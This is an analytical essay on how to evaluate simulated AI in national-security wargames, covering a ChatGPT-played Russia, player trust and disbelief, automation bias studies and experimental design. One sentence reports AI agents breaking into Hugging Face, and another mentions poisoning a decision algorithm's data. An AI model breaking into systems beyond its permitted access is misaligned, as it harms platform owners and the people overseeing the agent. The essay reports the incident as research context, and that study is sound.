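Written judgements can be more informative than scores. The National Security Institute at George Mason University collected them for its Arctic wargame of November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve member countries played NATO, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The institute wanted to test the AI opponent and did not grade the human players.

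The crisis begins when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchors in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. Both sides made an opening move at the same time and then played four more turns. In each turn, the countries submitted their own priorities, then had thirty minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they failed to agree, the alliance took no action, but individual countries could still act.

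ChatGPT had to produce a single national decision each turn. Its prompt weighted Russian institutions, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily, and penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. A gamemaster checked the moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. The institute's account gives the length of the five turns as about 24 hours in total in one place and about 24 hours each in another. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the simulated Russia had about five hours or a whole day to arrange each response, which they would need to know to judge whether a government could act that fast.

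After the game, the attachés evaluated the AI's behaviour, and four Russia specialists who had not played sent written assessments. They considered whether the moves were operationally plausible and fitted Russia's strategic culture and its way of escalating.

Both groups recognised the AI's preference for ambiguity and deniability. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage of the boarding and began deniable underwater operations. In another move, it invented a legal basis for the Russian presence, and the attachés argued over how to answer a false claim that sounded respectable. Some said the speed of its replies kept them under pressure.

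Participants felt that the AI most lacked the psychology of a real leader. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, never tried to intimidate another head of state in a private call, and never reacted out of proportion. One specialist said it was logical and measured, which the Kremlin often is not. Its plans also ran smoothly every turn, while real Russian operations suffer from supply bottlenecks, corruption, poor communication and false reports to superiors. Participants also felt that it sometimes kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did.

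The institute attributes much of this to its own prompt, which described Russia as a set of institutions and omitted Putin's personal style and military intelligence. It also suspects that language models default to reasonable, consensus-style answers. One game is not enough to separate the two causes, but rerunning the same moves with a profile of Putin in the prompt would be an easy test.

Some errors came to light only because someone present knew the subject. The AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. In another turn, it offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The gamemaster missed both errors in a light review, and a realism score would hardly have reflected either.

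Participants and specialists also complained that the AI did not explain its moves well enough for them to interpret Russia's intentions. That criticism is only partly fair. The real Kremlin does not share its deliberations with NATO, but attachés in a real crisis would have intelligence reports and past dealings to draw on. The institute proposes that the AI record which alternatives it rejected and why. This record would help gamemasters and evaluators, but showing it to players would make their opponent less realistic.

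The published findings combine the views of attachés and specialists, which differed widely on some points, and do not state how many people held each view. They describe the AI as having long-term objectives but later criticize it for lacking a clear one, citing its proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment. The specialists' opinions carry particular weight because the specialists had not spent the day as the institute's guests or felt the pressure of the game.

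### Resembling Russia and resembling an AI system

The game used ChatGPT to represent a human government, so all these judgements concern how closely the AI resembled Russia. They are not evidence about whether a simulated AI resembles real AI.

This difference changes which features count as faults. Instant replies, steady behaviour and a lack of temper would have been plausible if the same software had represented an AI network commanding Russia's Arctic forces. Wounded pride would have been strange. The attachés would also have been much less qualified to judge, because their knowledge of Moscow would not have included how such a network fails.

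When an AI plays a state, organisers can also compare its actions with what the real state did in the same situation, which does not rely on opinion. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* does this for an AI opponent in 50 historical scenarios. Organisers cannot yet do the same for an AI command network in a war between major powers, because there is no historical record to compare it with.

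### Who can judge what

Few people understand both how governments handle a crisis and how the AI system would behave. Diplomats know how quickly an ally would call after a warning, and officers know who would take the warning to the minister, but they may not know whether software trained on satellite images would mistake a drill for an attack. An engineer may know that but not realize that a cabinet would get only one line of the output, read aloud by an aide.

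Schneider told the Hoover Institution that her team is studying whether working in technology or the military, or being a student, affects how people play its AI game. In her experience, expertise matters more in technical or tactical games than in those about grand strategy. She was describing how people play, but the same probably applies to judging realism, because whether a sensor system would make a certain mistake is a technical question. Using chatbots doesn't give people that expertise. About 91 per cent of players in the detective study used generative AI every day, which would help them recognise how a chatbot talks but not how a missile-warning tool fails.

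Participants can vary a lot, even within one series. Smith and colleagues mixed policymakers with and without technical knowledge of AI, because both would be involved in a real crisis. But one of their four sessions consisted of eleven current or former government officials, and another of eleven analysts and one official. If these two groups had rated the AI's realism differently, the difference could have been due to who attended.

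An average rating can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose eight officials give the AI adviser an average of 4.5 out of 5 for realism, and four engineers give it 1.5. The overall average is 3.5, which looks like mild approval, although neither group holds that view. If the organisers instead invite four officials and eight engineers, and each group's average stays the same, the overall average falls to 2.5, which looks like mild disapproval of the same AI. Organisers should therefore ask each group about the things it knows and report the answers separately.

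### Why approval is weak evidence

Even well-qualified players judge a simulated AI against the AI they expect, so they can accept an unrealistic one or reject a realistic one. An AI that seizes the missiles may seem realistic because players know it from films, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear launch to a machine. The danger can be much less dramatic. Biddle recounts a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. If a designer had written this scenario in 2023, some players would probably have objected that a human would check the report first.

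Professional wargamers have expectations too. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect escalation in their border-crisis game, but their AI players were peaceful. An expert with the same expectations might have given those players a lower score on a realism form.

Expectations of AI have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that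 AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

This is awkward for organisers, because the people whose judgement of a crisis they value most may resemble the superforecasters. If such a group had been shown an accurate picture of late 2026 in early 2025, they might have called the AI too capable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Many players would have dismissed that as far-fetched two years earlier.

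The errors are not uniform, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where forecasters expected 40 per cent and AI reached 40.7. They underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points, so participants in exercises about AI-enabled attacks may also expect too little of the AI. Most forecasters were also right, by Todd's account, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. An official who doubts that a ministry would adopt a new system within a year may therefore be right, even if wrong about what the system can do. Forecasting test scores is a different task from judging behaviour in a scenario, so these results suggest a likely bias but do not measure it.

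Perceived realism can change while the simulated AI stays the same. Schneider's remark about science fiction in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, which Vox published on 4 June 2026, concerned a scenario set in May 2026. The remark is a designer's impression, not a set of ratings, but it suggests that a low score from an early session could partly have reflected when the session was held.

### Six questions for the cabinet exercise

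The questions below are for the exercise with the fictional missile-warning adviser. Eight officials play the cabinet. Four engineers who have built sensor systems watch the exercise, then read the specification and the adviser's log. For questions 2 to 4, people answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), or choose "I cannot judge".

| Question | Who answers | When |
|---|---|---|
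| 1. Did the adviser do anything this turn that a real system of this kind would not do? If so, what? (Yes, no, not sure, or I did not pay attention to it) | Everyone | After each turn |
| 2. A cabinet could receive a warning in this form at this stage of a crisis. | Officials | Before the debrief |
| 3. A system with these sensors would make these mistakes. | Engineers | After reading the specification and log |
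| 4. A system of this kind could need 40 minutes to revise an estimate. | Engineers | After reading the specification and log |
| 5. When could a government first have such a system in service? (Already, by 2028, by 2036, later, never, or I cannot judge) | Everyone | Before the debrief |
| 6. What did you compare the adviser with? (A system I have worked with, a chatbot, news reports, a film, or something else) | Everyone | Before the debrief |

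None of these questions asks whether people would trust the adviser enough to rely on it, or whether they noticed a feature that the organisers had varied. Question 5 separates "not yet" from "never", which an ordinary realism rating combines. Question 6 shows what participants based their other answers on.

Suppose the participants answer as follows (all numbers are invented). Seven of the eight officials agree that a cabinet could receive such a warning. All four engineers find the 40 minutes realistic, but three say the mistakes are not. They explain that the operators would have adjusted the software after two false alarms in one drill, whereas this adviser repeats its error until the drill ends.

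The organisers can still report which officials claimed the authority to overrule the adviser, because that depended only on a believable warning reaching the cabinet. They should hold back the number of officials who caught the false alarm, which may be too high because a repeated error is easier to notice than one that disappears after a day. They can fix this by changing that line of the specification and running the exercise again.

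Suppose that six of the eight officials answer question 5 with "later" or "never", while all four engineers answer "already". Five of those six had compared the adviser with a film. The next group's briefing should then include a page on what existing warning tools do, but the organisers have no reason to make the AI weaker. If the six had instead compared it with a system they had worked with, the organisers should ask them what that system could not do, and ask the engineers about their answers before changing anything.

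## Separating doubts about the exercise from distrust of opaque AI

An official in the missile crisis may refuse to act on the AI adviser's warning because she thinks no real system would give it. This is disbelief, and it means that something is wrong with the exercise. Or she may accept that her government could own such a system but be unwilling to act on its warning without knowing the reasons for it. This is distrust, and it may be exactly what the organisers set out to study. In both cases the bombers stay where they are and the log of moves looks the same.

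The player's words can also be misread. If she tells the facilitator that no real system would say this, she is criticising the scenario. If she says it in role to the defence minister, she may mean that the AI adviser has broken down or that the neighbouring state has hacked it. Both are sensible suspicions about a system she accepts as part of the story. What she does next is usually a better guide. Sending a technician to inspect the adviser suggests she is still playing, while asking who wrote the scenario suggests she has stopped.

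### Four combinations of belief and trust

Players can also follow a system they do not believe in, so the two attitudes combine in four ways. The table uses two terms from psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is at least as good as a person's.

| Attitude to the simulated AI | Typical behaviour | What an analyst may conclude |
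|---|---|---|
| Believes in it and trusts it | Acts on the warning, perhaps after a quick check | People in this role might rely on such a system. This is automation bias only if they skipped checks they had the time and means to make |
| Believes in it but distrusts it | Asks for reasons, looks for a second source, waits | The distrust is a finding, and so are the reasons for it. This is algorithm aversion only if the system is at least as good as whatever the player relied on instead |
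| Disbelieves it but goes along with it | Follows the warning because the plot seems to need it | Nothing about reliance on AI, because the player was trusting the organisers |
| Disbelieves it and distrusts it | Ignores the output, jokes about it or argues with the facilitator | Nothing about distrust of AI until the organisers have repaired the exercise and run it again |

Organisers easily miss players who go along with an AI they disbelieve, because those players don't complain. An official may reason that nobody would convene an exercise over a false alarm, and so disperse the bombers at once. The analyst then reports automation bias, although the official was only cooperating with the exercise. A player may also believe some features of the AI and doubt others. A former radar officer might accept the adviser's estimates but find it absurd that it answers typed questions, so it helps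 to record which features each player doubts.

### The experts' questions at Carnegie's Taiwan workshop

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop they ran for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They discussed an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan with experts on technology and on the region, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked about the system behind it. They needed to know why it recommended a course of action before they could have any confidence in it, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and the experts still had to be convinced by its advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow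 decisions in a crisis.

The experts questioned the assistant instead of dismissing it, which looks like distrust in people who believed in it. People also ask how a system works when a scenario includes too little detail about it. If the experts still held back after a good explanation, they distrusted the machine, but if nobody could answer them, they may have been reacting to a gap in the scenario. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not say what the organisers answered or how many experts took part.

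Some of the delay may also have come from the experts' inexperience with the assistant, since Chivvis and Kavanagh expect training and earlier experience to matter a great deal. One expert had the opposite worry, that people might hesitate to contradict an AI, and compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. But that was a prediction about other people, and the experts' own reaction to the assistant is somewhat better evidence.

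### Opacity that comes from the exercise

A system is opaque if its users cannot see why it produced an output. Many real AI systems are opaque even to their makers. An engineer who trains a neural network on satellite images often cannot say which features of an image led to a particular estimate. A fictional AI is opaque because it has no inner workings to disclose.

A government that owned an opaque warning system would have test results, a manual, a supplier to call and operators who had watched the system for months. The half-page about the bombers gives players none of these, so they face more opacity than real officials would. If an organiser reports that players distrusted an unexplained machine, the short briefing may have caused that distrust.

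The opposite error is also possible, with players trusting the simulated AI more than they would trust the real one. This can happen when a staff member playing the adviser explains its advice too fluently, as in the earlier example. A live language model may also explain itself too fluently, and the reasons it gives may not match the process that produced its answer.

For each question that players are likely to ask, the organisers should therefore decide whether the real operators could answer it. If so, the players need an answer too. Otherwise, the organisers should present the gap as a fact about the system, for example by saying, "The supplier tested it on ten years of past movements, but cannot say why it gives any single estimate." This keeps the adviser opaque without leaving players to wonder whether the organisers forgot something.

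Asking players to suspend disbelief can also distort the result, because players may take "please accept the scenario" as an instruction to accept the AI's advice. A safer wording is "Assume that your government owns this system. It is up to you to judge whether it is right."

### The European Leadership Network's nuclear simulation

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a more recent workshop, where participants used an early prototype of a "digital twin", in this case a software model of a nuclear crisis that responds to a group's decisions. The European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future leaders concerned with security, ran the workshop. The participants came from its network for younger members and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers.

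Every group played the same crisis three times. In the first round, they had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added AI-based warnings about where bias might enter a decision. The warnings did not include recommendations.

Some participants said that "the AI gave us confidence", while others complained that "we didn't know what it was optimising for". Groups tended to treat outputs that matched their expectations as support, and one participant said that the AI's output "confirmed what we were already thinking". Groups were more likely to set aside an output that contradicted them than to explore it. Few groups identified moments when users would stop to ask about the model's assumptions, the limits of its data or how to spot an error.

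Carnegie's experts had asked such questions at once. The form of the AI may explain part of the difference. Carnegie's assistant was only a description, so the experts could learn more about it only by asking. The European prototype displayed graphs, sliders and confidence intervals, and participants said the clear graphics made its outputs seem credible. This explanation is only a guess, because the two workshops also had different participants and crises. Organisers could test it by giving one group a printed warning and another the same warning on a polished screen.

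### What the three rounds can show

Because the rounds always came in the same order, the effects of practice and technology are mixed together. Suppose a group escalates in the second round and negotiates in the third. The bias warnings may have led it to negotiate, but by then the group had also seen the crisis twice and learned where escalation led. Changing the order for some groups would help. Using separate groups for each condition would be better still, because players would not bring knowledge of the scenario from earlier rounds.

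Running the rounds in a different order would still reveal little about trust in an opaque adviser. The rounds varied hostile uses of technology and the bias warnings, but none compared an adviser that explained itself with one that did not. The evidence on trust comes from participants' remarks, many of them about how leaders would behave in a real crisis. According to the summary, trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective", but in the detailed account participants mostly suggest that people may trust selectively. Such informed opinion is useful for choosing what to test, but it is weaker evidence than a record of groups accepting some outputs and rejecting others.

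Pogrebna and Paul also state that they did not aim to evaluate a model's accuracy. That was reasonable for a workshop about group behaviour, but it means nobody can tell whether the participants who gained confidence from the AI trusted it too much, since relying on a system that is nearly always right would not be a mistake.

Nor is it necessarily a bias to trust an AI more when it agrees with you. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that the neighbour's movements are a drill, and thinks that the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer it gives. By her own reckoning, the chance that the adviser is right depends on what it says:

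P(right | it says "drill") = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

P(right | it says "attack") = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

She has good reason to trust the first answer more, but the second should still raise her estimate of an attack from 10 to 31 per cent. Her trust becomes a bias if she ignores that change or had no good grounds for her initial estimate. To tell justified trust from bias, organisers need to ask players for their own estimate before the AI gives one. The workshop report does not describe organisers doing this.

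### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Misplaced trust is easier to recognise in a task with right answers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

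People's experience of AI affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. These figures count good changes as well as bad ones, so they measure reliance on AI in general, not just automation bias. The estimate for the most experienced is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the 0 to 1 scale of AI knowledge and experience.

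People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often, so a player who refuses to change an answer may be confident in their own judgement rather than distrustful of the machine. The description of the system's testing made less difference to people with little general trust in AI, so adding test results to a briefing may influence only those players who were already open to AI.

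In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice alone, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. West Point's training may explain the gap, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

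Both groups seemed much more prone to algorithm aversion. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures are probably too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to that total, so it seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

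The cadets' response to testing is more informative. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. In an exercise with only an AI adviser, analysts could easily have mistaken the cadets' wariness of any adviser still in testing for distrust of AI.

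### Blame for an AI weapon's accident

Distrust can also extend to an opponent's AI. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. One was about a rival's weapon that kills by accident, and the other was about intelligence that an AI had analysed. According to Chivvis and Kavanagh's summary of the first experiment, participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved.

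The experts may have blamed the rival for trusting a dangerous machine, but they may also have doubted that the killing was an accident. Chivvis and Kavanagh think leaders would tend to see aggressive behaviour by an enemy's AI as something its designers intended, even when a malfunction caused it. In a game with a scripted misfire, such as the Hoover Institution's Taiwan scenario, organisers should therefore ask players whether they believed the misfire was an accident before treating retaliation as a judgement on AI weapons.

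### Distrust among serving officers

Surveys of military personnel suggest that distrust of AI also exists outside wargames. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who rated their trust in AI systems used in an imaginary war. Each officer rated nine systems with randomly combined features, including purpose, precision and amount of human control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed its use.

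All three averages for precision are above the midpoint of the scale, so these officers leaned towards trust. Yet Lushenko (2024) reports in a commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. People can be sceptical of an idea in general and still give a fair rating to a system with stated properties. Anyone who writes in an exercise report that "officers distrust AI" should therefore include the question the officers answered.

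Disbelief may affect these ratings too. Lushenko acknowledges that random combinations can produce unrealistic systems, such as an AI that relays communications and causes civilian deaths, but argues that they reflect the uncertainty of military planning. Even so, an officer may give such a system a low score simply because its description makes no sense. Lushenko also asked officers to explain their ratings in their own words, and their explanations could reveal this problem.

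*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a much more realistic simulated AI, a copy of a real targeting aid's interface and functions, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. Because the copy closely resembled a system in military use, disbelief in the simulation is less likely to explain the aversion than it would be with a printed half-page. The effect of the explanations suggests that opacity caused some of the distrust.

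These were military personnel, and civilian ministers may react differently. Officers' attitudes to a system may also be a poor predictor of whether they use it. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American commanders relied heavily on the Maven system to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. An officer who distrusts a system may still have orders to use it. Distrust in an exercise is therefore better evidence of what officers want to know about a system than of whether their organisation would adopt it.

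### When distrust is sound judgement

Distrust of an opaque AI system can be justified, although analysts are sometimes tempted to treat all of it as a failing that training should cure. The fictional adviser specified earlier displays 85 per cent at a typical alarm, but only about 27 per cent of its alarms are true. An official is therefore right to refuse to disperse the bombers until she has seen the log of past alarms, and a colleague who acts at once is merely lucky if the attack is real.

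Users of an unexplained system also have no way to notice when it faces an unfamiliar situation. If the adviser lists the three readings behind its estimate, someone may realise that all three come from the same large drill. It is just as practical to ask what a system optimises for, because software designed to miss as few attacks as possible will sound more false alarms than software that also weighs the harm of a needless mobilisation. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that an assistant built by a defence ministry might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere, so it is reasonable to ask who made it. Such caution could even make a crisis safer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make leaders more careful about using it for early warning and strikes.

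However, people can have good reason to trust a system they can't explain. Few ministers could explain how radar works, but they rely on it because it has a long record. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that explanations can even encourage misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

Refusing to rely on an automated system can be as deadly as relying on it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure with Patriot missile systems, whose operators had an established practice of deferring to the automated settings. In 2003, errors in the systems' automated tracking and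 identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

Whether a player's distrust is sound depends on the evidence available and the consequences of waiting. Organisers can learn a lot by watching how players respond to better evidence. An official who accepts the system's warning after seeing its good record on past alarms was being careful, while one who still rejects it and prefers a human analyst with a worse record is showing algorithm aversion.

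### A procedure for telling the two apart

Neither workshop is reported to have asked the same participants both whether they found the simulated AI believable and whether they would rely on it. The two aircraft experiments did not measure believability either. Exercise designers can collect both answers with modest preparation, as illustrated here for the missile crisis.

1. Prepare the explanations. The questions from the two workshops are a good start: why the system recommends this, what data it used, what it optimises for and how anyone could tell that it was wrong. Add who built it and how they tested it. Write one answer to each, or a reason within the story why nobody can answer.

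2. Measure belief before the crisis begins. Show players the adviser's output from a quiet watch and ask whether a government could own such a system. Anyone who says no should say which feature seems impossible. (The earlier questions about realism can do this job if the organisers ask them at this point.)

3. Ask each player for a private estimate of the chance of an attack before the adviser gives its own. This shows whether a player who later ignores the adviser already had a firm view.

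4. Randomly give half the groups a version with explanations and the other half a version without. Both versions should contain the same warning and the same sensor readings, and the explanation should add only which readings raised the estimate. Otherwise it also supplies new evidence of an attack. Groups without an explanation can receive a page of equal length on how to read the display, so that both halves spend the same time reading.

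5. Make the warning false in some sessions of each version. An explanation that persuades players to follow every warning, true or false, has increased their trust without improving their judgement.

6. Ask about trust separately, before anyone learns whether the warning was true. One useful question is: "If your government owned exactly this system, would you act on this warning before a second source confirmed it?" Follow it with: "What would change your mind?"

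7. Record every question that players ask about the AI, whom they ask and what they do after the answer. "Which satellites does it use?" belongs to the story. "Is this meant to be like ChatGPT?" is about the exercise. Two people should sort the questions independently, without knowing which version the group received.

Suppose that 40 groups take part and nearly all the players find the simulated adviser realistic before the crisis. Of the 20 groups that receive no explanations, 5 act before confirmation, compared with 13 of the 20 that receive them. Opacity probably caused much of the distrust in this case. If the numbers are 5 and 6, the players may distrust the adviser for another reason, such as its record, or may simply prefer their own judgement. Their private estimates and their answers about what would change their minds should help show which.

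Suppose the numbers are again 5 and 6, but most players said at the start that no government could own such a system. The organisers can't report the result as distrust. They should correct the feature that players found impossible and run the exercise again. They should also avoid asking about belief only at the end and then comparing the believers in each half, because a good explanation can make the adviser more believable. The believers who received one would include people who would have been sceptics without it.

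An organiser with a single group of eight officials cannot make this comparison, but can hold back each explanation until somebody asks for it. If an official asks why the estimate rose, reads the three sensor readings and then changes her recommendation, the log will contain her question, the answer and her new decision in order. One such sequence cannot establish how common her reaction is, but it does show what she wanted to know before she would move the bombers and what answer satisfied her. A low realism score or a bare refusal would not have shown either.

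## Testing whether the AI changed players' decisions

The comparison between 20 cabinets that receive the adviser's explanations and 20 that do not is a small experimental wargame. An experimental wargame is an alternative conditions game in which the organisers assign the versions at random, vary only one feature and record all choices in the same form. It tests whether players would have acted differently with a different adviser or none.

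Random assignment matters because teams differ before play begins. If former air force officers sign up for the morning session and diplomats for the afternoon, and the organiser uses a different version in each session, any difference in decisions may be due to the players' professions rather than the version. With enough teams, random assignment spreads the professions roughly evenly across versions. Recording every team's decisions on the same form, such as a menu of responses, protects against biased classification. Someone who sorts free-text plans into "cautious" and "aggressive" may know which teams had the AI, and may see what they expect.

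It is easy to read too much into players' reactions without a comparison. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) reports that interviews, panel discussions and a tabletop exercise "validated many well-established risks", including the risk that attackers could poison an algorithm's data and so paralyse decisions or cause escalation. The players' agreement shows that informed people find this plausible. To learn whether poisoned data slows decisions, the institute would have needed to give some groups poisoned data and others clean data.

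### Why the opponent follows a script

A live opponent makes games hard to compare. Suppose the player acting as the neighbouring president in the missile crisis offers talks in one game and sinks a patrol boat within ten minutes in the next. By the third turn, the two cabinets face different crises. If only one has dispersed its bombers, the president's actions may be the reason, rather than the AI.

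Organisers can write the opponent's moves in advance so that players in every room respond to the same events on each turn. Wargamers call such a game 1.5-sided, because the players believe their rival is reacting to them when its moves are fixed.

The drawback of a scripted game is that the players' moves have no effect on the opponent. A cabinet that offers a concession and receives a missile strike in return may decide that talking is pointless, which will affect its later choices. The game also cannot show whether the concession would have worked. Scripted games are well suited to studying what people choose in a given situation, but poorly suited to studying how two sides provoke each other into war.

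### The CSIS games of 2023

Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran a game with a scripted rival in early 2023 and published the results in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, acted for the fictional Green State. Its nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was disputing maritime territory with Green State's small ally, Orange State.

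The players were randomly divided into two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Both groups received the same information about the crisis, the military balance and Green State's aims. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI differed. One group was told how extensively Purple State used AI compared with Green State, and the other was told that the extent was unknown.

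In round one, a standoff, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options each for diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses, graded from 1 to 6 by how far they escalated the crisis. In round two, Purple State fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green State advisers and perhaps 20 Orange State personnel. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple State's "battle network" to attack. A battle network links an armed force's sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making and weapons. In round three, Purple State struck Green State's own satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players also rated, from 1 to 6, how likely their response was to lead to nuclear escalation.

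| What the researchers compared | What players did | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Types of response, round one | Both groups combined several types, such as diplomacy with military moves | No |
| Strength of response, round one | Similar on average, but level 3 made up 36 per cent of choices (14) with the AI known and 60 per cent (23) with it unknown | No, for the overall comparison |
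| Part of the battle network to attack | With the AI known, players leaned towards decision-making. With it unknown, they leaned towards weapons | No |
| Risk of nuclear escalation, rounds two and three | Similar ratings in both groups | No, in either round |
| Military response, round three | Limited strikes with the AI known, a stronger conventional attack with it unknown | Yes |

CSIS leads with the null results, concluding that "varying levels of AI/ML capabilities had no observable effect on strategy". (ML stands for machine learning.)

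### Knowledge of the AI, not its level

The games do not support that sentence, because they did not vary the level of Purple State's AI. No group faced a rival without AI, and no group learned that the rival's AI was far better than its own. A medical trial would have the same limitation if every patient took the same pill and doctors told only half of them the dose. The trial might show whether knowing the dose affects patients, but it could not show whether the dose itself affects them.

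Even the effect of knowledge is hard to isolate. CSIS describes the AI in the first group's version as "known and balanced", so those players knew the two sides were roughly equal. Players in the other group could imagine an AI much stronger or much weaker than Green State's. If they attacked harder in round three, the cause may have been uncertainty or a belief that they were behind. A third group that knew for certain that Purple State was ahead would help separate these explanations.

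Purple State's AI also never did anything. Players in both rooms wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but worried that an automated warning system might mistake these for preparations to attack. The fear was reasonable, but under the script that mistake could not happen. The games therefore provide no evidence about whether such a system would misread a signal, and the report's claim that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes well beyond what they tested. Jensen and his co-authors partly recognise this gap, since they recommend adding groups that face no AI or a more capable one.

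### What 29 players could reveal

A null result is informative only if the study had a good chance of finding an effect. That chance is the study's statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For a comparison of two averages, with the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the smallest difference that a study would detect 80 per cent of the time is about:

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

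Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. With 14 and 15 players, the result is 1.04 standard deviations. An effect that large would put about 84 per cent of one group above the average member of the other. The games would probably not have detected a smaller effect.

Even if the two groups' average ratings of nuclear risk had been identical, with this many players the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 0.76 standard deviations in each direction. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point on the six-point scale, the true difference could have been as large as three-quarters of a point. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the players as independent, although they talked to each other in the same room.

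### The difference in mid-range signals

The difference between 36 and 60 per cent looks like a large effect. CSIS suggests that players unfamiliar with the rival's AI used level 3 responses to probe it. Those familiar with it chose more of the mildest responses (10 against 4) because they expected an AI-enabled network to notice weak signals.

The counts and percentages imply about 77 choices in total, since 14 is 36 per cent of about 39 and 23 is 60 per cent of about 38. Twenty-nine players with three choices each would have made 87. Some players may have picked fewer than three, but the mismatch is a reason to check the original forms before relying on any exact figure.

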